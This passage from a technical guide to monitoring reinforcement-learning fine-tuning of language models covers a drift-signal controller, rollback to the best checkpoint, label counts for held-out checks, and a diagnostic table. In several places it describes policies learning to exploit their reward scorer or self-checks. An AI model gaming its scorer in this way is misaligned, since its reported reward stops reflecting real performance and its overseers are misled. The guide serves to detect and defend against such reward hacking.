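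| 2 billion parameters | Off | 45.4% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 43.9% | 39.3% |
| 2 billion parameters | On | 45.6% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | Off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | On | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

The controller prevented most of the late decline. With the larger model, it also seems to have lowered the second-pass result by about two points. At a threshold of 0.05, the controller also corrected useful changes in the policy, which lowered the third-pass result to 52.4%, slightly below the result with no controller.

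D seems to react late when used as an alarm. With the larger model and no controller, the win rate had already fallen by three points at the end of the third pass, when D was only 0.11. The low D also makes the controller's benefit by that point hard to explain, since the controller should do nothing when D is below 0.2. D may have crossed 0.2 earlier and fallen back, or some of the apparent benefit may be variation between runs.

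Because the preference model is frozen, D measures change in the policy's replies, not reward drift in the sense used here. If the preference model also changed, D could rise because of either change. To separate the two, the team would have to use each new preference model to recompute the starting shares from replies saved at the start of training.

### Returning to the best checkpoint

A simpler approach is to save checkpoints and return to the best one when performance falls. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) tested this on programming problems, using a program to check the answers. In one long run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of problems solved rose from 25% to 81% in 50 updates and then fell almost to zero by update 200. The reward rule was fixed throughout, so reward drift can't have caused the collapse.

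Lin then trained in ten rounds of up to 20 updates. After each round, the next one started from the best checkpoint and was limited to the number of updates it took to reach that checkpoint, plus three. The final model solved 22.2% of problems, compared with 11.8% without this rule. Switching to GRPO without the rule gave 20.7%. Adding the rule to GRPO improved two of three runs, but the third collapsed in the last round and pulled the average down to 17.0%.

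The collapses typically began around update 17 of 20, so a check at the end of the round could detect the damage but not prevent it. The interval between checks has to be shorter than the time a collapse takes to develop.

Whether returning to the best checkpoint helps also depends on how checkpoints are scored. When Huang and colleagues applied this rule to their driving runs using the critic's scores, all eight policies it kept were worse than the ones they replaced. A team that picks the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward may likewise pick the one that exploits the scorer most.

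### How many labels are needed

Suppose the policy solves 60% of a set of held-out problems, and the team wants to detect a fall to 55%. The old and new checkpoints answer the same problems. On 10% of them only the old checkpoint is right, and on 5% only the new one is. Write d for the total share on which they differ (0.15) and δ for the fall (0.05). The number of problems needed is approximately

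n = ( z₁√d + z₂√(d − δ²) )² / δ²

Setting z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.84 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With these values, the team needs about 370 problems. If each checkpoint answered a different set, it would need about 1,200 problems per checkpoint. Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many problems if d stays the same.

These figures are for a single check. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% over 20 checks, the team can allow 0.25% for each, which raises the number of problems needed to about 800. If the team doesn't know in advance how many checks it will make, it can instead use a sequential test like the ones above.

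A team can reuse the same correct answers for every check, but it needs new human judgments whenever the replies change. Detecting that people prefer the new checkpoint's replies only 45% of the time takes about 620 comparisons per check. It may be more practical to run automatic checks often and ask people only when those checks indicate a possible problem or before a major decision, such as replacing the scorer.

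### What to log and what to do

The following records are enough for the tests described above:

- At every update, log the mean and spread of the raw rewards, reply length, entropy, the KL divergence from the starting model, the share of groups with equal rewards and the frequency of the most common answer.
- With every stored reward, save the scorer's version, including any rubric, instructions and comparison answers.
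- At every change of scorer, fill in the two-by-two table and measure the change in ranking on fixed answers. Compare both versions with outside labels on the policy's latest replies.
- At regular intervals, measure accuracy or human preference on held-out prompts. In an unfamiliar set-up, start with a check every 10 to 20 updates, since some collapses develop that quickly.

No single signal is reliable enough to decide what to do, but combinations of them can narrow down the cause.

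| What the checks show | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises, but the old scorer's averages and held-out accuracy are flat | A more generous scorer | Don't count the rise as progress, and stop if accuracy stays flat |
| Both scorers' averages rise while held-out accuracy falls | Errors that both scorers share | Roll back the policy and refresh the scorer with outside labels |
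| The scorer's ranking changes and agrees better with outside labels | A useful refresh | Keep the new scorer and re-score waiting replies |
| The scorer's ranking changes and agrees less with outside labels | A harmful refresh | Restore the old scorer and the last policy trained with it |
| The scorer is unchanged, and both reward and accuracy fall | Unstable training or forgetting | Roll back the policy and use smaller or fewer steps |
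| Nearly every group has equal rewards | No remaining signal | Stop, or add harder prompts or an outside signal |

In the second case, rolling back the policy alone is rarely enough, because the same scorer will reward the same exploit again.

An automatic stop should depend on held-out accuracy rather than the scorer's agreement with the correct answers. He and colleagues trained models to solve arithmetic puzzles and check their own solutions. Around update 200, the checks became less accurate as the policy shifted toward exploiting them, but they later recovered, and the true success rate rose throughout. A rule that stopped at the first drop in agreement would have ended a successful run. Such a drop is a good reason to save a checkpoint and label more replies before deciding whether to stop.

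The checkpoint that the team chooses needs a final test on problems that played no part in earlier decisions. If ten equally good checkpoints each solve about half of 500 problems, and their measurement errors are independent, the highest score will be 3.4 percentage points too high on average. A fresh set of problems removes this bias, as long as the team uses it only once.
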